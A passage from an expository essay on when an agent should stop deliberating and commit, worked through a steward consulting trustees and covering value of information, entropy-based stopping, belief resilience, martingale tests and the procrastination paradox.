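To see why, suppose the steward has a lead of 1 and can consult one more person, whose reliability is *x*. If *x* is between 0.5 and 0.7, the answer is worth nothing, because even a contrary answer won't justify changing programmes. Above 0.7, the steward should follow whatever this person says, and the answer is worth 100*x* − 70, which is 10 at a reliability of 0.8 and 30 at a reliability of 1. The trustees have a reliability of 0.7, the highest at which the answer is still worth nothing.

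Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible states and signals, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives conditions for the same result in a more general setting. The result also depends on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the information moves an agent's beliefs on average. If the agent can obtain a given amount in the most useful form, the value of information has diminishing returns from the start and even a small amount is worth something, whereas a small amount in the least useful form is nearly always worthless.

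Suppose the steward, again with a lead of 1, could search the founder's papers for a letter that would settle the question. If the chance of finding one were about 11 per cent, the search would reduce the steward's uncertainty by about a tenth of a bit on average, as much as another trustee's answer would. The trustee's answer is worth nothing by itself, but the search is worth 3.4. So when an agent's next question seems pointless, it may do better to look for a different kind of question, with a small chance of a decisive answer, than to stop.

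### When one step is enough

The one-step rule is optimal in the monotone case, where an agent that would stop under the rule now would also stop in every position it could reach by continuing. Hay and colleagues prove a version of this for choosing computations. The steward's problem isn't monotone, because under the rule the steward stops at a lead of 1 but asks at a tie, and one contrary answer turns that lead into a tie.

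They also describe a problem that does have this property. An agent must choose between a familiar method, which succeeds half the time, and a new one, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can first test the new method in simulation. If a success is worth 1, then after *n* trials the next trial is worth at most 0.25/(*n* + 3). This limit falls with every trial, whatever the results, because each new result moves the estimated success rate less than the one before. If each trial costs 0.02, the same fraction of the prize as the steward pays, an agent following the best rule never runs more than nine trials.

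The steward has no such limit. A trustee's answer at a tie is as informative after 40 answers as at the beginning, because the steward already knows how reliable trustees are and is uncertain only about the founder.

### A fixed cost for refining options

London and Mohseni apply a one-step rule to refining options. If thinking has no cost, an agent has no reason to stop refining. Their Theorem 14 (Theorem 7 in the latest version of the paper) adds a cost *c* for each refinement.

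Let Δᵢ be the expected gain from refinement *i*, counting from zero. The theorem assumes *vanishing returns*, meaning that each gain is smaller than the one before and that the gains approach zero:

$$\Delta_i > \Delta_{i+1} \geq 0, \qquad \lim_{i \to \infty} \Delta_i = 0$$

If the cost is greater than Δ₀, the agent should not refine its options at all. Otherwise it should carry out every refinement up to and including number *t*\*, the last one whose expected gain is at least the cost:

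$$t^* = \max\{t : \Delta_t \geq c\}, \qquad \text{net gain} = \sum_{i=0}^{t^*} (\Delta_i - c)$$

For example, if the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and each refinement costs 2, then *t*\* is 2. The agent makes three refinements, numbered 0, 1 and 2, for a net gain of 17.5 − 6 = 11.5.

This theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption of vanishing returns. If every gain is smaller than the last, then once a refinement isn't worth its cost, no later one will be, so an agent only needs to look one step ahead to decide whether to stop. London and Mohseni say the assumption captures what happens when an agent exhausts the most valuable distinctions, but they do not derive it from their account of refinement.

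If the agent's values have an upper limit, the expected gains from further refinements must eventually become small. Suppose no option can be worth more than 100 and the best one is now worth 50. The expected gains can't total more than 50, so at most 25 refinements can each have an expected gain of 2 or more.

But the gains from successive refinements need not shrink in order, just as the gains from the steward's questions to the trustees don't. If it heard five trustees and followed the majority, successive answers would add 20, 0, 8.4, 0 and 5.3 to its expected value. With refinements, the steward might first consider which firm should do the scanning, for an expected gain of 0.5, and only then think to ask how the scanner holds the books, for an expected gain of 10. If each question costs 2, the pair is worth 6.5 after costs, but an agent that looked only at the first would stop there,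 because 0.5 is less than 2.

Considering the most valuable distinctions first would avoid this problem, but an agent can't rank distinctions it hasn't noticed. The expected gains may also change as the agent learns, so avoiding the problem would require them to keep falling whatever it discovered. London and Mohseni leave a fuller analysis of optimal stopping, with uncertain costs of refinement, to future work.

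### How many questions a decision can justify

Even when the gains come in no particular order, the *value of perfect information* limits them. That value is how much an agent would gain from learning the truth for certain before it chose. For the steward at the start, it is 100 − 50 = 50.

An agent following the best rule must expect to do at least as well as it would by committing now. If *N* is the number of questions it will ask, then

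$$E[\text{value of final choice}] - c\,E[N] \;\geq\; \text{value of choosing now}$$

The final choice can't be worth more, on average, than a choice made with perfect information. Rearranging gives

$$E[N] \;\leq\; \frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{c}$$

Hay and colleagues prove this for any such problem with a fixed cost per computation. For the steward, the limit is 50/2 = 25, about four times the 6.4 questions it expects to ask. They also show that an agent following the best rule eventually stops with probability 1, because a rule with an infinite expected number of questions would have an infinite expected cost.

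The limit also provides a rough stopping rule, because no further inquiry can be worthwhile once the value of perfect information falls below the cost of one question. For the steward, the value of perfect information is 100 times the probability that the leading interpretation is wrong. It falls from 15.5 at a lead of 2 to 3.3 at a lead of 4 and 1.4 at a lead of 5, where the steward would stop under this rule. The rule requires almost no calculation, but it stops too late, whereas the one-step rule stops too early. Stopping at a lead of 5 has a net value of 74.3, and the best lead is between the stopping points of the two rules.

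*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses these two limits to estimate the value of continuing. The one-step value is usually too low and the value of perfect information too high, so the method learns a weighted average of these two values and a third, the value of perfect information about only the relevant facts. At a lead of 1, for example, the steward's next answer alone is worth 0, perfect information is worth 30, and continuing under the best rule is worth 22.7 before subtracting costs.

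The limit of 25 applies to the average, so a particular inquiry can run longer. After the steward's first answer, the lead is 1. Each further pair of answers has a 37 per cent chance of raising the lead to 3, which ends the inquiry. Otherwise the lead is still 1, though the side that is ahead may have changed. The steward therefore finishes after three answers in 37 per cent of cases, but asks more than 25 questions in about 4 cases out of 1,000.

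By then the steward has lost more value by deliberating than perfect information could have added at the start. Hay and colleagues use a similar example to show that this can happen to an agent that makes no mistakes. With a lead of 1, the steward can expect 81.9 from continuing and 70 from committing, whether it has asked one question or 25, so it should not commit merely because of the value it has already lost.

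### A long stalemate

If 20 trustees have answered and are split ten to ten, the steward is back at a tie, where continuing is worth 79.9 and committing is worth 50. It should therefore keep asking, just as it should at the start. Many people would instead conclude from such a split that the choice doesn't matter much.

In a model by Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, an agent chooses between two items while receiving a continuous stream of noisy signals about the value of each, and every unit of time it spends deciding reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. In one version, the agent knows the difference in value between the items but not which is better. The best rule is then to choose once the evidence favors one item by a fixed amount, however long that takes. The agent treats an even balance of evidence after a long time as noise, because it is sure that the two items aren't equally good.

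In the other version, the agent has to learn the size of the difference as well. An even balance after a long time now suggests that the items are nearly equal in value, so further inquiry has little to offer. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the agent should stop when the estimated difference between the items exceeds a threshold that falls steadily towards zero. They know of no exact formula for it, but report that this is a good approximation:

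$$\bar{k}(t) = \frac{1}{2c\,\alpha^2\,(\sigma_0^{-2} + \alpha^{-2}t)^2}$$

Here *c* is the cost per unit of time, α measures the noise in the signals, and σ₀² is the variance of the agent's initial beliefs about each item. If *c* is 0.05 and α and σ₀² are both 1, the threshold is 0.4 at time 4 and 0.1 at time 9.

The steward would be in a similar position if it weren't sure that the founder had a preference. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent probability that the founder had none, in which case either programme is worth 50 and each trustee is equally likely to name either one. Each pair of conflicting answers then raises the odds that the founder had no preference by a factor of 0.25/0.21, or about 1.19.

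| Answers heard, evenly split | Probability that the founder had no preference | Value of the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

If the trustees are still divided after 60 answers, the next answer is worth less than the delay it causes. A steward that assumed from the start that the trustees are not indifferent will never reach this point, however long they remain divided. Whether an agent keeps asking during a stalemate can therefore depend on an untested assumption about the stakes.

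Late commitments are as reliable as early ones when the threshold is constant, but when the threshold falls over time, they depend on weaker evidence and are more often wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues developed their model partly because many experiments on human choice show this decline in accuracy, with slower decisions less likely to match the option people usually choose.

The threshold also depends on how the cost of delay changes over time. If that cost falls quickly enough, an agent should demand more evidence as time passes. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in a version of the model where the agent can stop only at a finite set of times, any pattern of thresholds is optimal for some pattern of costs. An observer who knows when an agent stopped, but not what the delay cost, can't tell whether it deliberated too long.

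### When delay shrinks the prize

A fixed loss per question is a suitable way to model a trustee's time, but decay may destroy a share of whatever the collection is worth. Suppose each question reduced the prize by 2 per cent of its remaining value instead of by a fixed 2. The best lead would still be 3, with an expected value of 81.7. It would also be 3 if the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, because a larger prize would increase the benefit of learning and the loss from waiting by the same factor. Under a fixed loss of 2, the larger prize would raise the best lead to 6.

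A simple model in continuous time gives a formula for how long to wait. An agent will win an amount if it chooses correctly and lose the same amount if it doesn't, and its initial chance of being right is one half. Learning closes the gap between this and the best accuracy it could ever reach at a rate *k*, while delay shrinks both the possible win and the possible loss at a rate *r*. The expected value of choosing at time *t* is

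$$A\,e^{-rt}\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

where *A* depends on the size of the stakes and the best attainable accuracy. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change which *t* is best, so both drop out. At the best time, the rate of improvement from learning equals the rate of loss from delay:

$$k\,e^{-kt} = r\,(1 - e^{-kt}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\ln(1 + k/r)}{k}$$

If learning halves the remaining gap every year, *k* is about 0.69. The agent should then choose after 3.0 years if *r* is 0.1, a loss of roughly 10 per cent a year, and after 1.3 years if *r* is 0.5. An agent that learns more slowly should wait longer. If it needs ten years to halve the gap, it should wait 7.6 years when *r* is 0.1. However slowly it learns, it should never wait longer than 1/*r*, which is ten years in this case.

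Much of this patience comes from the payoffs. A bet at even odds, with as much to lose as to win, is worth nothing, so the agent gives up nothing by postponing it at first. The steward's wrong choice is worth 0 rather than a loss, which means that acting immediately is worth half the prize. With these payoffs, and perfect accuracy attainable in the long run, the best time is

$$t = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k+r}{2r}$$

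The agent that halves the gap every year should now wait 2.0 years instead of 3.0, and an agent that learns no faster than the prize shrinks should act immediately. The best waiting time still doesn't depend on the size of the prize, but it does depend on what happens after a mistake. Both formulas set the stopping date in advance, but an agent that can see the evidence as it arrives should stop sooner when the answers agree.

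An agent that delays may also lose out because someone else acts first. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two players, such as companies developing a self-driving car, who can each investigate whether a risky project will succeed before starting it or giving it up. Whoever starts first earns more, and neither can see what the other has learned or done. A player with no rival would investigate until its belief passed a fixed cutoff. With a rival, there can be an equilibrium in which both players choose immediately without investigating, even if investigating is free. Each expects the other to move at once, so taking time to learn could mean losing the advantage of starting first.

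## Stopping when answers or beliefs settle down

The rules in the previous section compare the value of another question with the loss from delay. To use them, the steward must know how much the right choice is worth and measure a trustee's time on the same scale. Many agents lack these figures. They can instead ignore the stakes and track their own uncertainty. They keep asking questions as long as they learn something from the answers, and then commit.

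### Measuring uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an agent gives interpretation *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when every interpretation is equally likely. Two equally likely interpretations have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and 1,024 have an entropy of 10 bits.

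The *information gain* of a question is the amount by which the agent expects the answer to reduce its entropy. At a lead of 2, for example, the steward's entropy is 0.623 bits. The next trustee will favour the leading reading with probability 0.638, which would reduce the entropy to 0.377 bits. If the trustee opposes it, the entropy would rise to 0.881 bits. The probability-weighted average is 0.560 bits, so the information gain is 0.063 bits.

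| Lead | Entropy (bits) | Information gain of the next answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.623 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.377 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.015 |

If the steward asks only when it expects to gain at least 0.05 bits, it will commit at a lead of 3, which is also the best lead to stop at when each answer costs 2. Unlike an agent following the one-step rule, it won't stop at a lead of 1, because it still expects to gain 0.1 bits from the next answer.

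### A limit on the number of questions

A threshold of this kind limits how long the agent can expect to deliberate. Let *H*₀ be its entropy at the start and *g*ₜ the information gain of question *t* at the moment of asking. Each gain is the expected difference between the entropy before an answer and the entropy after it, so when the gains are added up, everything cancels except the first entropy and the last:

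$$E\Big[\sum_t g_t\Big] = H_0 - E[H_{\text{final}}] \;\leq\; H_0$$

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. If the agent asks only when the gain is at least θ, then θ times the expected number of questions can't exceed the total gain, and

$$E[N] \;\leq\; \frac{H_0}{\theta}$$

For the steward, this limit is 1/0.05, or 20 questions. It expects to ask only 6.4, because most answers yield well over 0.05 bits and it stops with 0.377 bits of uncertainty left. The limit has the same form as the earlier limit of 25, with bits in place of value, and it also applies only to the average number of questions.

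The limit holds only if the initial entropy is finite. Suppose the steward wanted to know exactly how many years of public access the founder would have given up to save one binding. The answer could be any number in a range, so specifying it exactly would take infinitely many bits. The steward could ask each trustee whether the figure was above or below the middle of its current estimate. If trustees were right 70 per cent of the time however fine the question, every answer would provide 0.119 bits and the steward would never stop.

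The set of interpretations must also stay fixed. A third interpretation as likely as the other two would raise the entropy from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, and an agent that kept thinking of new interpretations could exceed any limit calculated at the start.

### Robots that stop asking

The rule comes from research on robots that learn what a person wants by asking. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot shows someone two ways of doing a task, such as two paths for an arm reaching across a table, and asks which is better. The robot models the person's score for each path as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and learns the weights from the person's answers.

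The robot chooses the question with the highest information gain, which is its own uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have in answering. At a tie, the steward has 1 bit of uncertainty about what a trustee will say, and a trustee who is right 70 per cent of the time has 0.881 bits, which gives the 0.119 in the table. An earlier method, called volume removal, considers only the robot's uncertainty. A robot using it to learn a preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which the person can't tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same path twice counts as a perfect question under that method. In practice, questions eventually become too fine to yield more information, because people can no longer distinguish the options.

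To decide when to stop, the robot subtracts a cost *c*(*Q*) from the information gain of each question *Q*. With ω for the weights and *q* for the answer, it looks for the question that achieves

$$\max_Q \;\big[\, I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \,\big]$$

By Theorem 3, the robot should stop if and only if this maximum is negative. The proof relies on answers overlapping in what they reveal, so that several more questions together yield no more on average than the sum of what each would yield if asked now. None of these questions has a higher net value than the best one available now, so if that one's net value is negative, the whole batch's is too.

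This argument covers batches of questions that the robot fixes in advance, but a robot that decides after each answer whether to continue can sometimes do better. Suppose the steward wants to maximise information minus 0.05 bits per question. If it stops at a lead of 3, as the theorem recommends, it gains 0.623 bits from an average of 6.4 questions, or 0.303 bits net. If it stops at a lead of 4, it gains 0.793 bits from an average of 9.3 questions, or 0.325 bits net. At a lead of 3, the next answer is expected to add less than the 0.05 bits deducted for asking, but it may reduce the lead to 2, where further questions are again expected to add more than that. The theorem's rule can therefore stop slightly too early even by its own standard. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, repeats the theorem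 but acknowledges that choosing the most informative question at each step has no theoretical guarantee when later questions depend on earlier answers.

The 2019 experiments used four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task, the researchers generated 100 simulated users with random weights, who answered with some error. In all four tasks, the robot learned the weights faster from questions chosen for information gain than from questions chosen for volume removal.

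Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule with a cost for each question, which was lower when the two paths differed mainly in one feature. The cost included a constant term, which they set using 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the value that would have ended the questions once learning had levelled off, then averaged these values. When they applied the rule to 100 new users, it stopped close to the point where the total information gained, minus the total cost, was highest. It did so again when every question had the same cost.

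This supports the rule less than it may seem to. The researchers set the cost so that the robot would stop when learning levelled off, so the experiment couldn't show whether that was the right time to stop. They also scored the rule on information minus cost, which it is designed to maximise, rather than on how well the robot then did its task.

Their study with people didn't test stopping. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a physical robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, regardless of how much the robot had already learned. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. The 2020 paper repeats the simulated test of stopping, again without human users. In another of its studies, participants complained about waiting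 about 45 seconds while the robot worked out each question. A cost based only on the person's effort in answering would not include this delay.

### What a bit is worth

An answer can be very informative without changing what the agent should do. Suppose the founder might have wanted the objects intact for any of eight equally likely reasons, such as the bindings, the handwritten notes in the margins or the smell of the paper. All eight favor sealing the books away. A steward that treated each reason as a separate interpretation would begin with 2.5 bits of uncertainty instead of 1, but the extra 1.5 bits would not affect its choice. It could spend years learning which reason the founder had, because every answer would be informative enough to exceed the threshold.

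The steward can avoid this by grouping all the interpretations that favour the same programme and measuring its uncertainty about which group is right. But it still has to decide how many bits of information justify asking a trustee a question, and that requires a way to weigh bits against the trustee's time.

If each answer costs 2, a threshold of 0.05 bits implies that a bit is worth 40. This value happens to suit the steward's problem well. At a cost of 0.2 per answer, it gives a threshold of 0.005 bits and a lead of 6, and at a cost of 0.02 it gives 0.0005 bits and a lead of 9, which are the best leads for those costs. If the steward kept the threshold at 0.05 bits when answers cost 0.2, it would still stop at a lead of 3, with a net value of 91.4 instead of 96.4. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, a bit would have to be worth 400. The steward therefore can't set a sensible threshold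 without some idea of the stakes, though it had hoped not to need one.

The steward's value of 50 per bit can be badly wrong for a different decision. An action might be worth 100 under an interpretation with a probability of 99 per cent and −5,000 under another with a probability of 1 per cent, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting now has an expected value of 49, and learning which interpretation is correct first would raise it to 99. This gain of 50 is the same as the steward's gain from learning the founder's intention for certain, but the uncertainty here is only 0.081 bits, so each bit is worth about 620.

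In this case, one answer from someone who is right 70 per cent of the time yields about 0.005 bits, so an agent with a threshold of 0.05 bits would act without asking. But if the answer pointed to the dangerous interpretation, the agent should do nothing, and the chance of avoiding the disaster makes the answer worth 5.3, more than twice the penalty of 2 for asking. An unlikely interpretation adds little entropy, whatever would follow if it turned out to be right.

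### Resilience instead of certainty

People often deliberate until they reach some level of confidence, such as 90 per cent. This works when the evidence is strong enough to get them to that level. But suppose the steward had heard from one trustee and gave the leading reading a probability of 0.70, and everyone left to ask had barely known the founder and would be right only 52 per cent of the time. To reach 0.90, the steward would need 17 more answers for the leading reading than against it. Even if that reading were correct, this would take about 425 answers on average and cost 850, for a prize of 100.

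An agent could instead stop when its belief is *resilient*, meaning that it expects further deliberation to change the belief very little. Resilience is different from certainty. Someone might give a probability of one half both to a coin landing heads and to rain tomorrow, but a weather forecast could easily change their estimate for rain, while nothing they could look up would change their estimate for the coin.

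Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that medical school is the right choice, and could spend a gap year thinking it over. They expect the year to move their estimate by about 20 percentage points either way, with about a 30 per cent chance that it will fall below 50 per cent and change their decision, so waiting may well be sensible. After the year their estimate is 58 per cent, but they expect another year to move it by only about 5 points. There is still a 42 per cent chance that medical school is the wrong choice, but only a 6 per cent chance that another year would change their mind. They are slightly less certain than before, but their estimate is much more resilient, so it is time to decide.

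Calculating the value of information leads to the same conclusion. If the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, the first year of thought is worth 8.8 and the second about 0.25. These figures come from beta distributions, which are often used to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 3 and 2 for the first year and 55 and 40 for the second. If each year's delay lost 2 in value, the first year would be worth the delay but the second would not.

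The steward can calculate exactly how resilient its belief is. The next answer will move the belief by 0.20 at a tie, and by an average of 0.17 at a lead of 1, 0.10 at a lead of 2 and 0.05 at a lead of 3. But like information gain, resilience leaves out the stakes. Even a tiny improvement on a 50% chance could be worth a lot to someone about to call the toss before an important match. Resilience also depends on what the agent can find out. Before there were weather forecasts, a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's rain was much more resilient than it is now, because there was nothing to consult.

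An agent that can't calculate its resilience can estimate it by recording its probability as it deliberates and checking how much it swings. If the swings have become small, more thought will probably change little. If they are still large but narrowing, more thought may settle the matter. The case is harder when the probability keeps swinging as widely as before, say from 0.7 in the morning to 0.4 in the evening and 0.55 the following week. The suggested rule is to commit once the swings have stopped narrowing, because a later guess will differ from the present one but isn't likely to be better.

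### Swings that never settle

One objection is that a coherent agent's beliefs don't behave like this. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, its present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. This is the *martingale property*, the counterpart for beliefs of the reflection principle that London and Mohseni apply to values. With π for the agent's probability and *t* for time, it is

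$$E[\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_0, \ldots, \pi_t] = \pi_t$$

At a lead of 2, for example, the steward's probability of 0.845 will rise to 0.927 with probability 0.638 or fall to 0.700 with probability 0.362, and the average is again 0.845. The property also explains why a very confident belief must be fairly resilient. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of rain cannot coherently expect a one-in-five chance of being only 60 per cent sure in an hour, because the average would be at most 92 per cent, even with complete certainty in the other cases.

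If an agent's probability for a belief has swung between 0.4 and 0.7 for months, then when it reaches 0.7 the agent can predict that it will soon fall. The agent should therefore move its probability near the middle of the range now, and the swings would disappear.

The rule's defenders can accept this and still find the record useful. Large swings may mean that the agent began with little evidence and is now finding strong considerations on both sides. Such swings are reasonable and should eventually narrow. Large swings may also mean that the agent overreacts to whatever it considered last, in which case it could move to the middle of the range and give each new argument less weight. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know how much a coherent belief can be expected to swing.

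### Movement and progress

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from the martingale property. The final version of their paper appeared in 2021. For a question with two possible answers, they compare how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it removes:

$$\text{movement} = \sum_t (\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \pi_t(1 - \pi_t)$$

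For any agent that updates by Bayes' rule from an accurate starting belief, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the source of its evidence. The proof is short. Over one step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to

$$(2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1})$$

The first factor is already known at time *t*, and the martingale property makes the expected value of the second zero.

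When the steward hears its first answer, its belief changes by 0.2, so the movement, which is the square of that change, is 0.04. Its uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so a belief that starts at one half has an expected total movement of at most 0.25, however long the inquiry lasts. Expected movement also equals the expected fall in uncertainty if the agent measures uncertainty by entropy and uses a matching measure of movement. Expected movement is then the information gain, so a coherent agent's belief is resilient exactly when the next question is uninformative.

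The test can show whether deliberation is making progress. In the medical-school case, a belief that went from 0.7 to 0.4 to 0.55 and back to 0.7 would add 0.135 to the total movement each time and leave the uncertainty unchanged. Someone who starts at 0.7 should expect a total movement of no more than 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin prove a formula that gives a coherent agent at most a 5 per cent chance of ever exceeding a total of 2.48, which this pattern would pass after 19 repetitions. The formula is cautious. For a belief that starts at 0.5, it gives a limit of 2.69, but their simulations suggest that the true figure is closer to 1.31.

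Excess movement means that the agent's belief tends to drift back towards a probability of one half, either because the agent overreacts to new evidence or because it forgets some of what it knew. Such an agent will overestimate the value of further deliberation, because it takes the movement as a sign that it has more to learn when much of it is noise. In data on 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, beliefs moved 20 per cent more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to in the second half, so an agent's past record may help to correct its present judgment.

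Long deliberation may be particularly prone to this error, because much of it consists of minor considerations. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

The test can't detect a mistake in a step that starts from exactly one half, because the factor 2π − 1 is then zero. A steward that jumped from 0.5 to 0.99 after hearing one trustee would show a movement of 0.24 and an equal reduction in uncertainty, so it would pass. An agent that overlooks some evidence but updates correctly on the rest will also pass.

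Too little movement in beliefs is harder to detect than too much. A coherent agent can become confident through many tiny steps, like an observer who grows slightly surer of a politician's victory each day without a gaffe. For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin prove, no single record of how a belief changed can show that it moved too little. This matters for stopping rules because an agent that interprets everything in favour of its current view will look resilient. The entropy of its beliefs will fall and their swings will narrow, so it will commit to an interpretation that it has hardly tested.

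Researchers can detect this kind of entrenchment by comparing many beliefs. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, by measuring how well a model's belief before a step of reasoning predicted the change that followed. They measured belief by having a second model rate how strongly the text at each point supported a conclusion. For a coherent reasoner, the slope relating prior belief to later change should be zero. When the models reasoned step by step, it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, meaning that they tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for questions about values, which came from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Instructions to think critically made little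 difference overall. On forecasting questions, where the researchers could check the outcomes, a stronger tendency was associated with less accurate predictions.

The effect of a slope of 0.103 builds up over repeated steps. Suppose the steward had heard one trustee, so that its belief was 0.70, and then reflected without asking anyone else. If each step of reflection increased the distance between its belief and one half by 10.3 per cent, its belief would pass 0.927, the probability it should have at a lead of 3, after eight steps. It would then commit on the word of one trustee.

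## How an agent can postpone for ever

Long deliberation and endless deliberation look the same for a while. A steward that waits for a lead of 3 will occasionally ask more than 25 questions, but it does finish. Planned delay ends too. In *Read This Paper Later*, Fischer models someone with consistent preferences who must finish a fixed amount of work by a deadline. Because this person prefers leisure sooner rather than later, the best plan leaves more of the work until near the end, but still completes it.

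An agent postpones for ever when its reasoning favours waiting at every step, even though it would rather act at some point than never. It may not intend to do this. In *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, Christensen and Murooka (2019) distinguish delay, where an agent puts a task off exactly as it planned, from procrastination, where it is less likely to do the task than it had planned.

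A bound proved by Hay and colleagues shows that an agent must eventually stop deliberating if it loses a fixed amount with each question, can gain only a limited amount, and correctly predicts what it will do and learn. An agent can postpone for ever only if at least one of these conditions fails.

### When waiting always improves the prize

Suppose an agent gets *t* units of reward for pressing a button after *t* steps. Whatever time it picks, pressing one step later would be better, so an agent that waits whenever waiting is better never presses the button and gets nothing. The philosopher John Pollock posed the same problem in 1983, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). He asked when the owner of EverBetter Wine, which improves with age for ever, should drink it.

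Landesman's *When to terminate a charitable trust?* (1995) describes a trust whose money grows faster than the poverty it will eventually relieve. If the fund grew by 5 per cent a year and the cost of helping one person by 2 per cent, the trust could help about 18 times as many people after 100 years as it could today, and about 330 times as many after 200. Whatever date the trustees choose for spending the money, they could help more people by choosing a later one.

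An agent can postpone for ever even when the prize is bounded. If a button's prize after t steps is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, the prize never reaches 1, but waiting one more step always increases it. The steward would be in the same position if answers were free and the paper did not decay, because committing would be worth 99.98 at a lead of 10 and slightly more at every larger lead.

If getting another answer doesn't reduce the steward's payoff, a value of 100 at every lead satisfies the earlier recursion. This value is correct as a limit, because the steward can get as close to 100 as it likes by waiting for a high enough lead. But continuing then appears to be worth exactly 100 at every lead, while committing is always worth slightly less. A steward that compares the two will therefore continue for ever and never receive the 100 it expects.

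When the prize has a limit, the agent can avoid postponing for ever by accepting an option close enough to that limit. A steward willing to give up 0.1 could stop at a lead of 9, after about 22 answers on average. No calculation determines how much the agent should give up, since it could always give up less, but any definite amount is far better than never committing.

A penalty for delay creates a best moment to stop only if it eventually outweighs the growth of the prize. If the prize grew by 3 with each question and each question carried a penalty of 2, the steward would still gain by waiting. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a paper on decision problems that could defeat advanced AI systems, describes an agent that can either tap a whole reservoir or maintain it for another step. If the agent believes its future is endless, it never taps the reservoir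 and keeps giving up utility to maintain it.

The same paper describes a game in which the agent starts with $2 and can quit or flip a coin. Heads multiplies its winnings by more than two. If flip *k* lands tails, the agent loses all its winnings and a further $*k*. If heads triples the winnings, the average gain from another flip is always positive, starting at 50 cents and growing with each flip. An agent that flips whenever the average gain is positive will eventually lose everything with probability 1.

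Like a penalty for delay, discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, creates a best time to stop only if the reward grows slowly enough. If each step reduces the weight of a reward by 10 per cent, the button that gives *t* units at step *t* is worth most after nine or ten steps, which tie at about 3.5. But if the reward grew by 20 per cent a step, its discounted value would still rise by 8 per cent a step, so there would be no best time to press the button.

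For the charitable trust, *The philanthropist's paradox* considers that the fund may eventually become large enough to solve all the world's problems. Further growth would then be worthless, and the trustees should spend the money. But the fund will never reach that size if the cost of solving those problems grows faster than the fund. Another reason to spend early is that a disaster might destroy everything first. With the growth rates above, a constant yearly risk of more than about 2.9 per cent would mean spending the money at once, while a smaller constant risk would still leave no best date. For some later date to be best, the risk would have to rise or the growth slow down.

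### Leaving it to a later self

Waiting improves the prize in these cases, but an agent can also postpone for ever when waiting gains it nothing, if it trusts its later self too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this *procrastination paradox* in 2013, and Fallenstein and Soares give a short version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent's goal is to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program.

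The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that it will still get pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent concludes that it needn't press it now. It waits, and at the next step it reasons the same way. It never presses the button, although pressing it at the start would have achieved its goal completely.

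The steward could make the same mistake after it had finished its questions and only had to order the scanning. Each day it would leave the order to the next day's steward, trusting that steward to place it or to have a good reason for waiting. The steward's trust each day would depend on its trust the next day, and there would be no final day by which it had to place the order.

To make this precise, suppose the agent reasons in a formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules for proving theorems. It presses the button by default and waits only if it finds a proof in *T* that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Call that claim *A*, and write □*A* for "*T* proves *A*". The agent can then construct this proof:

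1. If the agent waits now, at the next step it will either press the button or wait again.
2. If it presses, it achieves its goal, so waiting now was as good as pressing.
3. If it waits again, its program must have found a proof of *A*, so □*A* holds.
4. Whatever the later agent proves is true, so □*A* implies *A*.
5. Waiting again is therefore as good as pressing, so in both cases waiting now is as good as pressing, which is *A*.

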